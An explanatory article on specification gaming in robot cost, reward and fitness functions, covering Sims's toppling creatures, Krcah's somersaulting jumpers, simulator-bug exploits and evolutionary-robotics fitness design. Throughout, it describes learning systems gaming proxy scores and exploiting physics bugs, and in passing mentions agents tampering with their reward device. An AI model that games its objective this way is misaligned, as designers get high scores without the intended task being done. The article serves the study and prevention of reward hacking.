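# Cost-function hacking: how narrow robot cost functions get gamed, and why general ones are hard to write

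## What a robot cost function is and what it means to game one

In robotics, a cost function is a formula that assigns a number to each behaviour a robot might produce, with lower numbers for better behaviour. Engineers use cost functions because specifying every movement by hand is impractical for most robots. They write the formula, and an algorithm searches for movements that score well on it. Because the search uses only the formula, a robot can get an excellent score without doing its job.

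Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, gives an early and harmless example of gaming. A Lego robot with an onboard learning algorithm could go forward, left or right, and it received reward for staying on a marked path. By alternating certain moves, it could also creep backwards in a zig-zag, so it learned to collect reward by going up and down the first straight stretch instead of following the path around its bends. Its sensors were too crude for a reward based on position, so the fix was an extra reward for moving forward.

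### One idea under three names

Control engineers write a cost function and minimise it. In reinforcement learning, where a robot improves by trial and error, researchers write a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed, and maximise it. Evolutionary algorithms use a fitness function, a score that determines which candidates the algorithm copies and varies. The optimiser is the procedure that does the searching, and how it uses the score depends on its type.

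A trajectory planner uses the cost function while the robot is moving. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, the planner draws a batch of random action sequences, simulates the path each would produce, and computes each path's cost. It then acts on a weighted average of the sequences, giving more weight to those with lower-cost paths. It repeats this at every planning step.

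In reinforcement learning, most of the work happens during training. At each step the robot senses its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The algorithm adjusts the robot's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the robot senses into actions, to increase the total reward over time. An arm that moves parts from one tray to another might get +1 for each part it puts down correctly and a small penalty at each step for jerky motion.

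An evolutionary algorithm needs only one score per candidate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The algorithm breeds the controllers that got farthest to produce offspring that may walk farther still.

Whatever the optimiser, the score usually has the same form:

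J = w1·c1 + w2·c2 + ... + wn·cn

Each term c measures one thing the designer cares about, and each weight w sets how much a unit of that term counts relative to the others. *TACO* (2025), a paper on tuning quadrotor drone controllers, describes the weighted sum as typical and lists tracking error, stability and control effort as possible terms.

The weights matter as much as the terms. Suppose a robot is four metres from its goal, with a narrow doorway in between, and plans over ten time steps. The term c1 adds up the distance to the goal at every step, and c2 counts the steps the robot spends close to a wall. Standing still scores 40 on c1 and 0 on c2. Driving through the door at 40 centimetres a step scores 18 on c1 and, say, 3 on c2. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 5, driving totals 33, so the planner chooses to drive. If a designer raises w2 to 10, perhaps because the robot scraped a door frame,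 driving totals 48, which is more than the 40 for standing still, so the planner keeps the robot where it is.

Designers know that a robot can lower some costs by staying still, and they usually give more weight to reaching the goal. In *Robust Rigid Body Assembly via Contact-Implicit Optimal Control with Exact Second-Order Derivatives* (2026), a paper on robots that fit parts together, some cost terms penalise speed and others penalise any mismatch with the goal position at the end. A motionless robot would do perfectly on the speed terms, but the goal terms have much larger weights.

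### Proxies, sparse rewards and shaping

The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down. The optimiser works on a score that is a proxy for that objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) writes the true reward as R* and the proxy as R̂, and the learning algorithm has access only to R̂. A designer may write R̂ by hand or train a network to learn it from people's judgements. Either way, R̂ can differ from R*, and the damage occurs where R̂ is high and R* is low.

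A designer can sometimes specify only the intended objective, by rewarding the robot only when the task is complete. This is called a sparse reward. A robot that starts with random movements may never complete the task even once, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Reddy, Celani and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in 2016 with a simulated glider that had to climb on rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. This reward was very close to the actual goal, but the glider failed to learn from it in flights of realistic length. It learned best from a reward at every time step that combined the wind's vertical speed and vertical acceleration, which indicate how favorable the air is for climbing and only indirectly reflect height.

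A shaping reward is an extra reward for partial progress. It makes learning possible, but it also changes the score, which creates a risk of gaming. A group at the Niels Bohr Institute reported in 1998 that they had rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

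There is a known cure for this particular fault. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, in a result that *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates, that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the robot's situations before and after an action a, φ is any function that gives each situation a value, and γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The proof works because the value of each intermediate situation is added once and subtracted once over a whole run, so only the values at the start and the end remain. If φ is closeness to the goal and γ is 1, riding the bicycle in a full circle earns exactly zero, because the reward gained while moving toward the goal is lost while moving away from it.

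The guarantee preserves only the best policy under the original reward, so it does not help if that reward was wrong. It also does not cover a bonus that a robot collects at every step for holding some posture, because such a bonus does not cancel out.

### When a high score counts as gaming

Most later work cites the definition of specification gaming that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). It applies the term to behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. The lead example is a robot arm that flipped a Lego brick over instead of stacking it. Researchers use the related term "reward hacking" in different ways. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, treats the two terms as synonyms, while *Reward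 Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for the general failure and "reward hacking" for exploits of the reward signal or the evaluation. Skalse and colleagues have also formally defined hackability. "Cost-function hacking" is a descriptive label for the same failure in robots, not an established technical term.

Gaming requires both a good score and an unmet objective. A robot that fails and also scores badly has a poor optimiser, which more training or a better algorithm may fix. The same remedy can backfire when the problem is gaming. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole in a slightly wrong specification, where a weaker one would have missed it and landed closer to what the designer wanted. Engineers cannot use the training reward curve to distinguish gaming from success because it rises in both cases. *Deep Reinforcement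 Learning* (2026), a textbook whose examples include a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task, advises engineers to log real measures of the task separately from the reward.

Exploiting simulator bugs is harder to separate from gaming a cost function, and researchers disagree about whether to try. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues count this as specification gaming because they treat the designer's false assumption about the physics as part of the specification. Lehman and colleagues put exploited bugs in a separate category. Dharna and colleagues divide cases by whether the reward or the environment needs repair, and admit that the boundary is unclear. In one of their cases, a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever across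 an endless plain. The researchers fixed this by adding boundary walls to the environment and a penalty to the reward.

The distinction seems worth keeping for robots, even though it is blurry. A trick that relies on faulty simulated physics should stop working on real hardware, but one that relies on the cost function can still work there, as it did for the zig-zagging Lego robot.

Designers welcome some unexpected solutions. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo broke the conventions of expert play with move 37 of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the move turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, which was what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum according to how correct the specification was, with that move at one end and the flipped brick at the other. They concede that there is no objective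 way to tell the two kinds apart.

Whether a behavior counts as gaming depends only on the intended objective, as a humanoid described by Dharna and colleagues shows. Simulated walkers normally train under a rule that ends the trial once the torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues removed the rule and searched for as many gaits as they could find, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a value near zero was impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground. Someone compiling a catalogue of gaits would call this a discovery, while someone who wanted a walking robot would call the same motion a failure. Designers sometimes work out what they intended only after they have seen the result.

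### Where the gap comes from

According to Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lehman and colleagues add that optimisers readily find loopholes in a measure because exploiting one is often simpler than doing the task, and a search is likely to find the simpler solution first.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to list the causes of reward hacking and is now mainly of historical interest. Research on the subject was largely theoretical at the time, and the paper illustrates several of its six causes with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

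- Partially observed goals: the robot can judge the office only through its camera, so if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it can close its eyes.
- Complicated systems: the more complex the agent and the wider its choice of strategies, the likelier it is that some exploit exists.
- Abstract rewards: a concept such as "clean" may need a trained network to recognise it, and such networks can give absurdly high scores to odd inputs.
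- Goodhart's law: cleaning usually uses up bleach, but a robot with a reward for using bleach can pour it down the drain.
- Feedback loops: an algorithm that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular, until the clicks no longer reveal which advertisements are useful.
- Environmental embedding: some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it.

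The entries overlap (in the list, feedback loops are a special case of Goodhart's law), and several apply to any score. They don't settle how much of the task to specify, which every robot designer has to decide.

### Specific and general criteria

A cost function can use specific criteria, which state how to do the task, or general criteria, which state an outcome or a broad principle. For walking, specific criteria might prescribe the height of the torso, the lift of each foot and the rhythm of the legs, while a general criterion might score only the distance covered or the energy used per metre. Most working cost functions fall somewhere between the two.

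The standard advice in reinforcement learning is to keep the reward general by rewarding what you want done, not how to do it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. By the same reasoning, every added term is one more thing to exploit. Even the repair to the Lego robot carried this risk, because it rewarded a way of moving. If that reward had been weighted too heavily, driving straight off the path at the first bend would have scored better than turning.

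Designers seldom follow the advice in practice, for reasons the glider illustrates. A general criterion may give the robot too little to learn from. It may also leave the behaviour underspecified, since a humanoid can cover distance by sliding along on its hips. And it can still be exploited, in ways that a few specific terms might have ruled out.

Experiments with robots can test both positions. If detail is the main source of trouble, cutting terms from a cost function should eliminate exploits while the robot still learns the task. If generality is the main source, the robot should fail to learn the task without those terms, or settle on behaviour nobody wanted, and designers should have to put the terms back. Neither detailed nor general cost functions may be safer, in which case only the kind of exploit would change as a designer moves from one to the other.

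## Simulated creatures that fell over instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, evolved creatures in a physics simulation using a very general score. He let evolution change the body and its controller together, whereas most robot designers start with a fixed body and search for a way to control it. Each creature was a set of rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints. A small network used signals such as joint angles and ground contact to set the turning force at each joint. The genome, the coded description that evolution copied and altered, specified the dimensions of every block, the type of every joint and the wiring of the network.

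A typical run had 300 creatures. The program simulated each one for about ten seconds, scored it, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with altered or recombined copies of the survivors. Sims inspected the winners after 50 to 100 generations. For movement on land, a creature's score was its average horizontal speed, with no term for legs, posture or gait.

Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, describe the first attempts in a collection of anecdotes. Sims had hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over when the simulation started. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them farther. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points to a reel of "bloopers" that shows unexpected methods of cheating.

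### Why falling paid

A tall body has potential energy before it makes any movement. If a mass m drops from a height h, its potential energy mgh turns into kinetic energy ½mv², which gives

v = √(2gh)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The mass cancels out, and the formula has no term for a controller. A two-metre drop produces a speed of about 6.3 metres per second, a fast running pace.

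A toppling creature reaches a somewhat lower speed than this. The centre of mass of a uniform pole is halfway up, so it drops only h/2, and part of the energy goes into rotation and downward motion. The speed still grows with the square root of the height, so a taller pole reaches a higher speed.

The average speed over ten seconds is much lower than the peak. If a two-metre pole topples and then lies still, its centre of mass moves one metre sideways, for an average of 0.1 metres per second. That is slow, but the first generation of creatures was assembled at random, and most of them probably went nowhere. The somersaults also make sense, since a body that keeps tumbling after it lands covers more ground with the same energy.

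Falling was also easy to evolve. Each mutation that makes a block slightly longer raises the score immediately, whereas walking requires limbs, joints and well-timed forces that work together, and a creature with only some of these may not move at all. Sims's rules for muscles probably added to falling's advantage, because growing made walking harder while raising the score from falling. The maximum force at a joint was proportional to the cross-section of the blocks it connected, so a creature twice as large in every dimension had four times the strength but eight times the weight.

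### Letting the body settle

Sims kept the formula but added a step before scoring. The simulator ran with no friction and no joint forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum. Any tower that was going to topple did so during this step, so its fall did not add to its score.

After that change, evolution produced creatures that moved under their own power. Some crawled like inchworms or shuffled on the corners of their blocks. Others hopped, and a few rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage in the air. Sims used "walking" to mean any movement over land, so all of these counted as successes. An engineer who needed an upright gait would have rejected most of them and would have had to add more criteria to the score.

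The settling period removed the free fall but did not rule out every use of height. A tower with a wide enough base stays standing as it settles and can then push itself over. In a follow-up experiment the same year, Sims had pairs of creatures compete for a cube placed between them. He let the bodies settle first and started taller creatures farther back so that they could not just drop onto the cube. Some of the evolved competitors still reached it by stretching out and falling forward, which Sims reported as one of several strategies for reaching the cube.

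### Two scores for jumping

Peter Krcah extended Sims's method in a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues report that he tried to fix a flaw in his scoring and failed. His first score was the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This mostly worked, and evolution usually produced a creature about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still.

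This score counts a creature's height as well as its jump, so a tall creature can score well without jumping. If both have their centre of gravity halfway up, a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres scores about 14.5, while a motionless 30-centimetre tower scores 15.

Krcah then tried to measure the jump from the feet, scoring each creature by the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had been lowest at the start. A standing tower earns almost nothing under this rule, because its bottom block stays put. Some creatures scored nearly ten times better than before, which looked like a breakthrough until Krcah watched them move. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over, so that its foot ended up high in the air.

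The heavy head supplied almost all the energy as it fell, and the light pole needed little of it to swing up. How high the foot rose depended mainly on the pole's length. If the tenfold gain is relative to the earlier 7-centimetre jumps, a pole about 70 centimetres long would account for it.

The second score was more specific than the first because it singled out one part of the body. That detail closed the first loophole but created another. Krcah had fixed the choice of block at the start of the test, when the lowest block was the creature's foot. Once the creature was upside down, its foot was no longer the lowest block.

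Sims had used a slightly different measure in 1994, the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. The two scores can be written side by side, with z_b(t) as the height of block b at time t:

Krcah's second score = max over t of z_f(t), where f is the block that is lowest at t = 0

Sims's score = max over t of [min over b of z_b(t)]

If the program identifies the lowest part again at every instant, as the second formula does, a creature scores only while its whole body is off the ground. A tower then scores nothing, and neither does an upside-down pole while its head rests on the floor. Subtracting the starting height of the centre of gravity would also have stopped both of Krcah's exploits, but it would have rewarded a creature that starts folded up and merely stands. Lehman and colleagues end their account with the somersaulting poles and give no third score.

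### Sound scores and faulty physics

Even with a better formula, Sims had trouble with jumpers because of a bug in his simulator's physics, in the code that detects and resolves collisions. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. Height off the ground was a fair measure of jumping, and these creatures did reach that height in the simulated world.

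The swimmers exploited a different error. Sims's first simulator used Euler's method, which advances the motion in small time steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. For slow movements the error is small, but some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and so propelled themselves through the water at unrealistic speeds. A textbook example shows why fast motion matters. For a weight swinging back and forth on a spring, each step of Euler's method multiplies the energy by

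1 + (ωΔt)²

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, one swing per second adds about 0.4 per cent to the energy at each step, and five swings per second add about 10 per cent. A creature that twitches five times as fast therefore gains energy about 25 times as quickly per step, and no muscle has supplied it.

Cheney and colleagues found a third version when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used finer time steps for creatures with many cells, which it estimated to be less stable, and coarser steps for creatures with few. The creatures evolved to have only a handful of cells, which gave them long time steps. Their bottom cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision, and the program then pushed them out with a strong upward force. These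 pushes made the creatures vibrate across the floor. In response, the researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a creature and adjusted the calculation of the time step.

Simulator exploits need different fixes from the towers and poles. Rewriting the score would have been a mistake in all three cases, because the researchers wanted speed and jumping height. A more accurate simulator would not have helped with the towers, since a real tower falls over too.

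Energy accounting can help to separate the two. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the free-fall formula for this in an audit of current robot benchmarks. In one recording, a robot arm had correctly placed a can in a basket when the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single four-millisecond step, with no part of the robot touching it. The physics engine had registered a nonexistent overlap between the can and the basket wall and removed it all at once. To exclude ordinary drops, the audit flags an event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times √(2gΔz), the free-fall speed for the height Δz it has just lost. It also checks whether the robot could have moved the object indirectly, through another object.

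The centre of mass of a passively falling tower would always pass that comparison, but a creature thrown into the air by touching its own corners has energy that gravity did not provide. For a creature with motors, a fair test would also have to count the work done by its joints.

The simulator fault in that audit mostly made a good policy look bad, since 40 of one model's 44 failures on five container tasks involved an object that the simulator had thrown. It was sometimes harmless, because a can thrown out of the basket could land back in it. The robots were not exploiting the fault, but an optimiser that trains in a faulty simulator can learn to exploit such errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit overlapping bodies, spurious impulses or contacts that stick when they should slide. Which of these errors a policy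 can exploit depends on settings such as the time step and the collision geometry. Cheney's vibrating robots had exploited the same kind of error.

Patching eventually worked for Sims, whose creatures went on to evolve many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. But a designer who patches one loophole at a time learns about the next one only by running the search again. William Punch had less success when he searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a physics model that his physicist collaborators trusted. The first winning arrangement had every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, the next winner broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

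### What short scores and selected anecdotes can show

Sims's and Krcah's scores each measured a single outcome, and none of them prescribed a gait or a sequence of movements. A cost function can therefore be gamed even without many terms to trade off against one another. These cases also weaken the advice to reward only the outcome as a way to prevent exploits. Sims's measure, average speed over ten seconds, was still a proxy for something he had not written down, that the creature should keep moving by its own effort.

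It is less clear how far this lesson applies to real robots. Evolution could make Sims's creatures taller so that they fell farther, but a robot arm or a quadruped usually has a fixed body. Because the search could redesign the body, it found exploits that it could not have found by changing only the controller. A robot with a fixed body can still briefly gain speed by falling forwards, but it cannot keep raising its score this way over successive generations.

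The cases are even weaker evidence of how often short scores go wrong. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to digital evolution mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. People who had nothing odd to report had little reason to reply, and nobody counted the experiments in which a simple fitness function worked. Not all 32 anecdotes are about gaming. One of the four categories covers misspecified fitness functions, including some program-repair cases, and another covers legitimate solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations. The sequel by Dharna and colleagues has the same limitation, since it presents 26 curated anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented.

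Selective publication may also hide cases, because researchers tend to publish the final, successful experiment as if it had been the only one. Lehman and colleagues give this as a reason why the literature contains so few of these stories. Sims's own 1994 technical account contains two sentences about the falling creatures. Published papers therefore understate how often gaming happens, although the collection could overstate it by gathering the most striking cases. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between intended and actual selection is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, but they have not measured this and suggest a future survey of practitioners.

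First-hand accounts at least preserve details that change in retelling. In a popular summary of the collection, the blog AI Weirdness describes Krcah's first score as the height of the tallest block and the second exploit as a robot kicking up one long leg. A thin mast would have been enough for a high score under the blog's description, but the actual score required a creature to carry its weight high up. The blog's description of the kick omits the fall that supplied most of the energy.

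Well-documented anecdotes can show that an exploit occurred and how it worked. Sims and Krcah used different simulators and scores but got related exploits of height, so a quirk of one program is unlikely to explain them.

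## Obstacle-avoiding robots and how much the designer should specify

In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, published the same year as Sims's falling creatures, Floreano and Mondada (1994) ran evolution on a real robot with a fixed body. They wanted it to explore a small maze without hitting the walls. The robot could not grow taller, and there was no simulator with bugs to exploit, so any loophole had to be in the score, which had three factors where Sims's had one.

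The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled disc 55 millimetres across with eight infrared proximity sensors, six at the front and two at the back. It drove around a looped corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide. Evolution set the connection strengths of a small neural network that linked the sensors to the motors. Each generation had 80 candidate networks, which took turns driving the same robot for 80 moves of 300 milliseconds each. Between turns, the wheels ran at random speeds for five seconds so that a candidate did not start where the previous one had stopped. A generation took about 39 minutes, and a run of 100 generations took about 65 hours.

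### Three factors and three loopholes

At every move the program computed

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

and a candidate's fitness was the average over its turn. V is the average speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn, as a fraction of the maximum. Δv is the difference between the wheels' signed speeds, on a scale where 0 means that they match and 1 means that they run at full speed in opposite directions. The last variable, i, is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, from 0 in open space to 1 against an obstacle. All three lie between 0 and 1.

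The table applies the formula to the intended driving behavior and to three cheats. The inputs are illustrative, and i is 0.2 in mid-corridor because the walls were always fairly close.

| Behaviour | V | 1 − √Δv | 1 − i | Score | Score without the factor that is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in mid-corridor | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Spinning on the spot at full speed | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
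| Pushing against a wall with slipping wheels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving along the corridor with a slight curve | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 | – |

Each factor is needed. Without V, the driver scores 0.72, less than the robot that stands still. Without the straightness factor it scores 0.48, less than the spinner, and without the obstacle factor it scores 0.54, about half as much as the robot pushing against the wall. The square root makes the straightness factor penalise small deviations heavily. A wheel difference of 0.01 lowers the score by 10 per cent, and a difference of 0.25 halves it.

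Multiplying the factors also matters. If the designers had added them with equal weights, the driver would have beaten the wall-pusher only narrowly, by 2.3 to 2.0. Doubling the weight on speed would have put the wall-pusher ahead, 3.0 to 2.9. In a product, doubling V doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged, so the designers didn't have to choose such weights. The drawback is that a candidate that fails completely on one factor gets no credit for the others.

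### What evolved in the corridor

The best candidates of the first generations crept straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second, and most of the rest turned on the spot. By about the 50th generation, the best ones drove smooth laps without touching the walls. Floreano and Mondada repeated the experiment many times with similar results. They also tested some of the best networks among unfamiliar objects, under different lighting and on other Khepera robots, and the robots still drove without collisions.

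The best candidates evolved a speed limit that was not in the formula. The robot could reach 80 millimetres per second, but they never exceeded 48, even when the researchers extended evolution to 200 generations. Faster robots would often have crashed, because the sensors and motors updated only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed the robot would have travelled 24 millimetres between updates, and in the narrowest passages it had only 25 millimetres of spare width in total.

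The formula also scores driving forwards and backwards equally, yet in every run the robots came to drive with the six-sensor side in front. Those that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners that their two rear sensors could not detect, and they soon died out. The formula also doesn't measure how much new ground a robot covers, so a robot could have scored well by shuttling back and forth along one straight stretch without ever taking a bend. The robots may not have exploited this loophole because doing so would have meant driving half the time with poor sensing.

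So a fairly detailed score worked, and it still allowed solutions that the designers had not specified. But the task was simple. Floreano and Mondada chose it because a good hand-designed controller already existed for comparison, so they already knew what good driving looked like.

### Removing the straightness factor

Two years later the same researchers tried a less detailed score. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, cut the formula to

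Φ = V(1 − i)

and pointed out that a robot could now score reasonably well by spinning in place far from the walls. They also changed the robot's circumstances. It drove in an open arena of 40 by 45 centimetres and had a simulated battery that lasted 50 moves. One corner had a black floor with a lamp above it, and driving onto the black area recharged the battery at once. A candidate's turn ended when its battery ran out, or after 150 moves at the latest. The program added up the score for each move, gave nothing for moves on the black area, and divided the total by 150.

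The battery made spinning a poor strategy. A robot that spun at full speed in the middle of the arena could score at most 1 per move for 50 moves, which averages 0.33 over 150 moves. A robot that kept recharging could keep scoring for nearly all 150 moves, and the researchers estimated a practical maximum average of about 0.7.

After 240 generations and ten days, the best robot crossed the arena in long, nearly straight lines at almost full speed. It returned to the charger with about a tenth of its charge left, enough for roughly five more moves, and drove off immediately. The score had no term for straight driving or the charger.

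Floreano and Mondada saw this as support for replacing detailed fitness functions with a general survival criterion and letting the environment supply the constraints. The experiment is good evidence that this can work, but the designers still put some of their knowledge into the setup instead of the fitness function. They placed a lamp over the charger, gave the robot a battery gauge and a floor sensor, and gave it no score on the black area. They also changed the arena, the sensors and the network along with the formula, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the missing factor.

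The method was also fragile. When the researchers put small obstacles in the arena from the start, the robot did not learn to reach the charger regularly. They then waited to add the obstacles until the robot had learned to find the charger, but in a run of almost 1,000 hours, the best candidates reached the charger from only a few starting positions.

### Ranking scores by prior knowledge

By the late 2000s there were enough experiments of this type to compare. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) sorted them by how much the designer had to know about the solution to write the fitness function. When two experiments have equally hard tasks, they consider the one that used less prior knowledge more advanced, because more of its solution came from evolution. Their seven classes are listed below, from the most prior knowledge to the least.

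| Class | Prior knowledge | What earns a good score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Matching known correct outputs | Copying the recorded commands of a human operator |
| Behavioural | High | Acting in a prescribed way | Turning when the front sensors detect something |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | A simple skill at first, then harder ones | Driving about, then driving to a target |
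| Tailored | Moderate | A mixture of prescribed actions and results | Facing a light, plus reaching it |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | The same result in ever harder surroundings | Collecting pegs in a sequence of arenas |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Doing better than another robot | Predator and prey robots |
| Aggregate | Very low | The final result only | The number of objects in a nest when time runs out |

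Behavioural terms are specific criteria in the sense used so far, and aggregate terms are general ones. Nelson and colleagues explain the risk of behavioural terms with the example of a robot that earns fitness by turning when its front sensors fire. The robot learns to turn rather than to avoid objects as such, and the designer assumes that turning will prevent collisions.

Tailored scores can contain a milder version of the same bet. Giving a light-seeking robot credit for getting closer to the lamp can reward it for entering a dead end, even though closeness seems like a neutral measure of progress. In a building with walls and corridors, the closest spot may be on the wrong side of a wall.

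Nelson and colleagues class both Khepera formulas as behavioural, including the short one that Floreano and Mondada had described as a general survival criterion. Wheel speed and sensor readings describe what the robot is doing, and neither formula measures whether it has got anywhere. Removing a term from a formula therefore doesn't necessarily make it measure results.

### Fitness space

A single scale of prior knowledge does not capture some differences between scores. In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai proposed three scales, which they collectively call fitness space.

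- Functional to behavioural: a functional score measures how the controller works, such as the frequency at which it swings a leg. A behavioural score measures the effect, such as the distance walked.
- External to internal: an external score needs information that the robot cannot get for itself, such as its exact position from an overhead camera. An internal score uses only the robot's own sensors.
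- Explicit to implicit: an explicit score imposes many constraints and an implicit one few. The number of terms is a rough guide.

The two classifications use the word "behavioural" in nearly opposite ways. Nelson and colleagues use it to mean prescribing how the robot acts, whereas Floreano and Urzelai use it to mean judging the effects of what the controller does.

Floreano and Urzelai illustrate the scales with two imaginary scores for a legged robot:

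f1 = 2a + b·d

f2 = c + d

Here *a* rewards a chosen frequency of leg movement, *b* is the distance covered, *c* is the activity of the motors, and *d* is the state of a bump sensor under the belly, with the best value when the belly is off the floor. The first score is more functional, external and explicit. They expect it to produce efficient gaits of a specific kind, but to require more generations, a larger population and equipment to measure distance. The second needs no outside equipment, but they concede that it may produce robots that dance without moving forward much.

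The formula for f1 also has a loophole. Because its two parts are added, a robot could get the full 2a by lying on its back and waving its legs at the right frequency. More detail would have ruled out the dancing robot but allowed this one.

Floreano and Urzelai favour internal scores because they work outside the laboratory and stop engineers from demanding behaviour that the robot's sensors cannot support. But these scores rely on the robot's own readings, which can be wrong. The Khepera's V measures how fast the wheels turn, so a robot with slipping wheels could score well on speed while going nowhere, and only the obstacle factor stopped that.

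### The bootstrap problem

Scoring only the result relies less on the designer's judgement than behavioural terms do, but it can fail at the start of evolution. Suppose a robot has to find scattered objects and carry them to a nest, and its fitness is the number it delivers. Randomly wired controllers cannot navigate or recognise an object, so they all score zero. Selection then cannot favour any controller over another, and the population drifts at random. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem.

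The problem quickly becomes severe as lucky successes get rarer. If one random controller in 100 could deliver an object by luck, a generation of 80 would have roughly a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one success. If only one in 100,000 could, the chance would be 0.08 per cent, and the first success would take about 1,250 generations on average. At the Khepera's 39 minutes per generation, that is about 34 days of driving before selection could begin. Sparse rewards cause the same problem in reinforcement learning, including for robot arms learning to stack bricks.

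The corridor experiment avoided the problem because its score gave credit for partial success. A robot moving at 2 millimetres per second has a V of only 0.025, but that was enough to put the early leaders ahead of the other robots.

A score based only on results can still work if luck produces a few early successes. Floreano and Urzelai gave a Khepera robot a two-stage task in which it had to drive over a black patch at one end of an arena to switch on a lamp, then go to a grey area under the lamp at the other end. Its fitness was the fraction of 500 time steps that it spent on the grey area with the lamp on, so switching on the lamp earned nothing by itself. Evolution still solved the task. Networks whose connections kept adjusting while the robot drove did best, with a fitness of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for networks with fixed connections.

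The fixed networks used a simpler strategy than the intended sequence. They constantly drove the same looping path around the arena, with some attraction to the switch and the lamp, and eventually passed over both. The score did not penalise this. When the researchers transferred the controllers to a larger robot in another arena, the fixed network they tested averaged 0.07 over ten trials, while the adjusting one averaged 0.32. Whether the loop counts as gaming depends on whether the designers wanted the lamp lit in one arena or a robot that could find a switch and a lamp elsewhere.

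In the same study, fixed networks with a more compact genetic code scored exactly zero in all ten runs. Floreano and Urzelai attribute this to the code, which gave all the connections into a neuron the same strength, but the bootstrap problem could produce the same scores. Scores that stay at zero therefore do not show whether the scoring is too demanding or the controller cannot do the task.

Adding terms is the usual way to fix the bootstrap problem, but it can also cause the problem. Floreano and Urzelai warn that a long list of constraints may be too hard for a random population to satisfy. When the factors are multiplied, a candidate that scores 0.5 on each of three factors gets 0.125 overall, while one that scores 0.5 on each of ten gets about 0.001.

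### What detail costs and what it buys

Nelson and colleagues accept that results-only scores often fail to get evolution started, but they still regard them as necessary for complex behaviour. They object to behavioural terms because evolution then mostly refines a strategy the designer already had in mind, and stalls once the score no longer separates good candidates from better ones.

The survey by Nelson and colleagues only partly supports this argument. Of the 53 projects it tabulates, 34 used behavioural or tailored scores and ten used aggregate ones. Nine of those ten involved making a robot walk, drive or fly, tasks in which even a clumsy candidate usually achieves something measurable. The tenth involved a robot dog that pushed objects. Of the four behaviours the survey singles out as most complex, three evolved under scores that used relatively little prior knowledge, and one under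 a score that selected for a known solution. Nelson and colleagues also suspect that most failed attempts were never published, so the survey cannot show how often either type of score fails.

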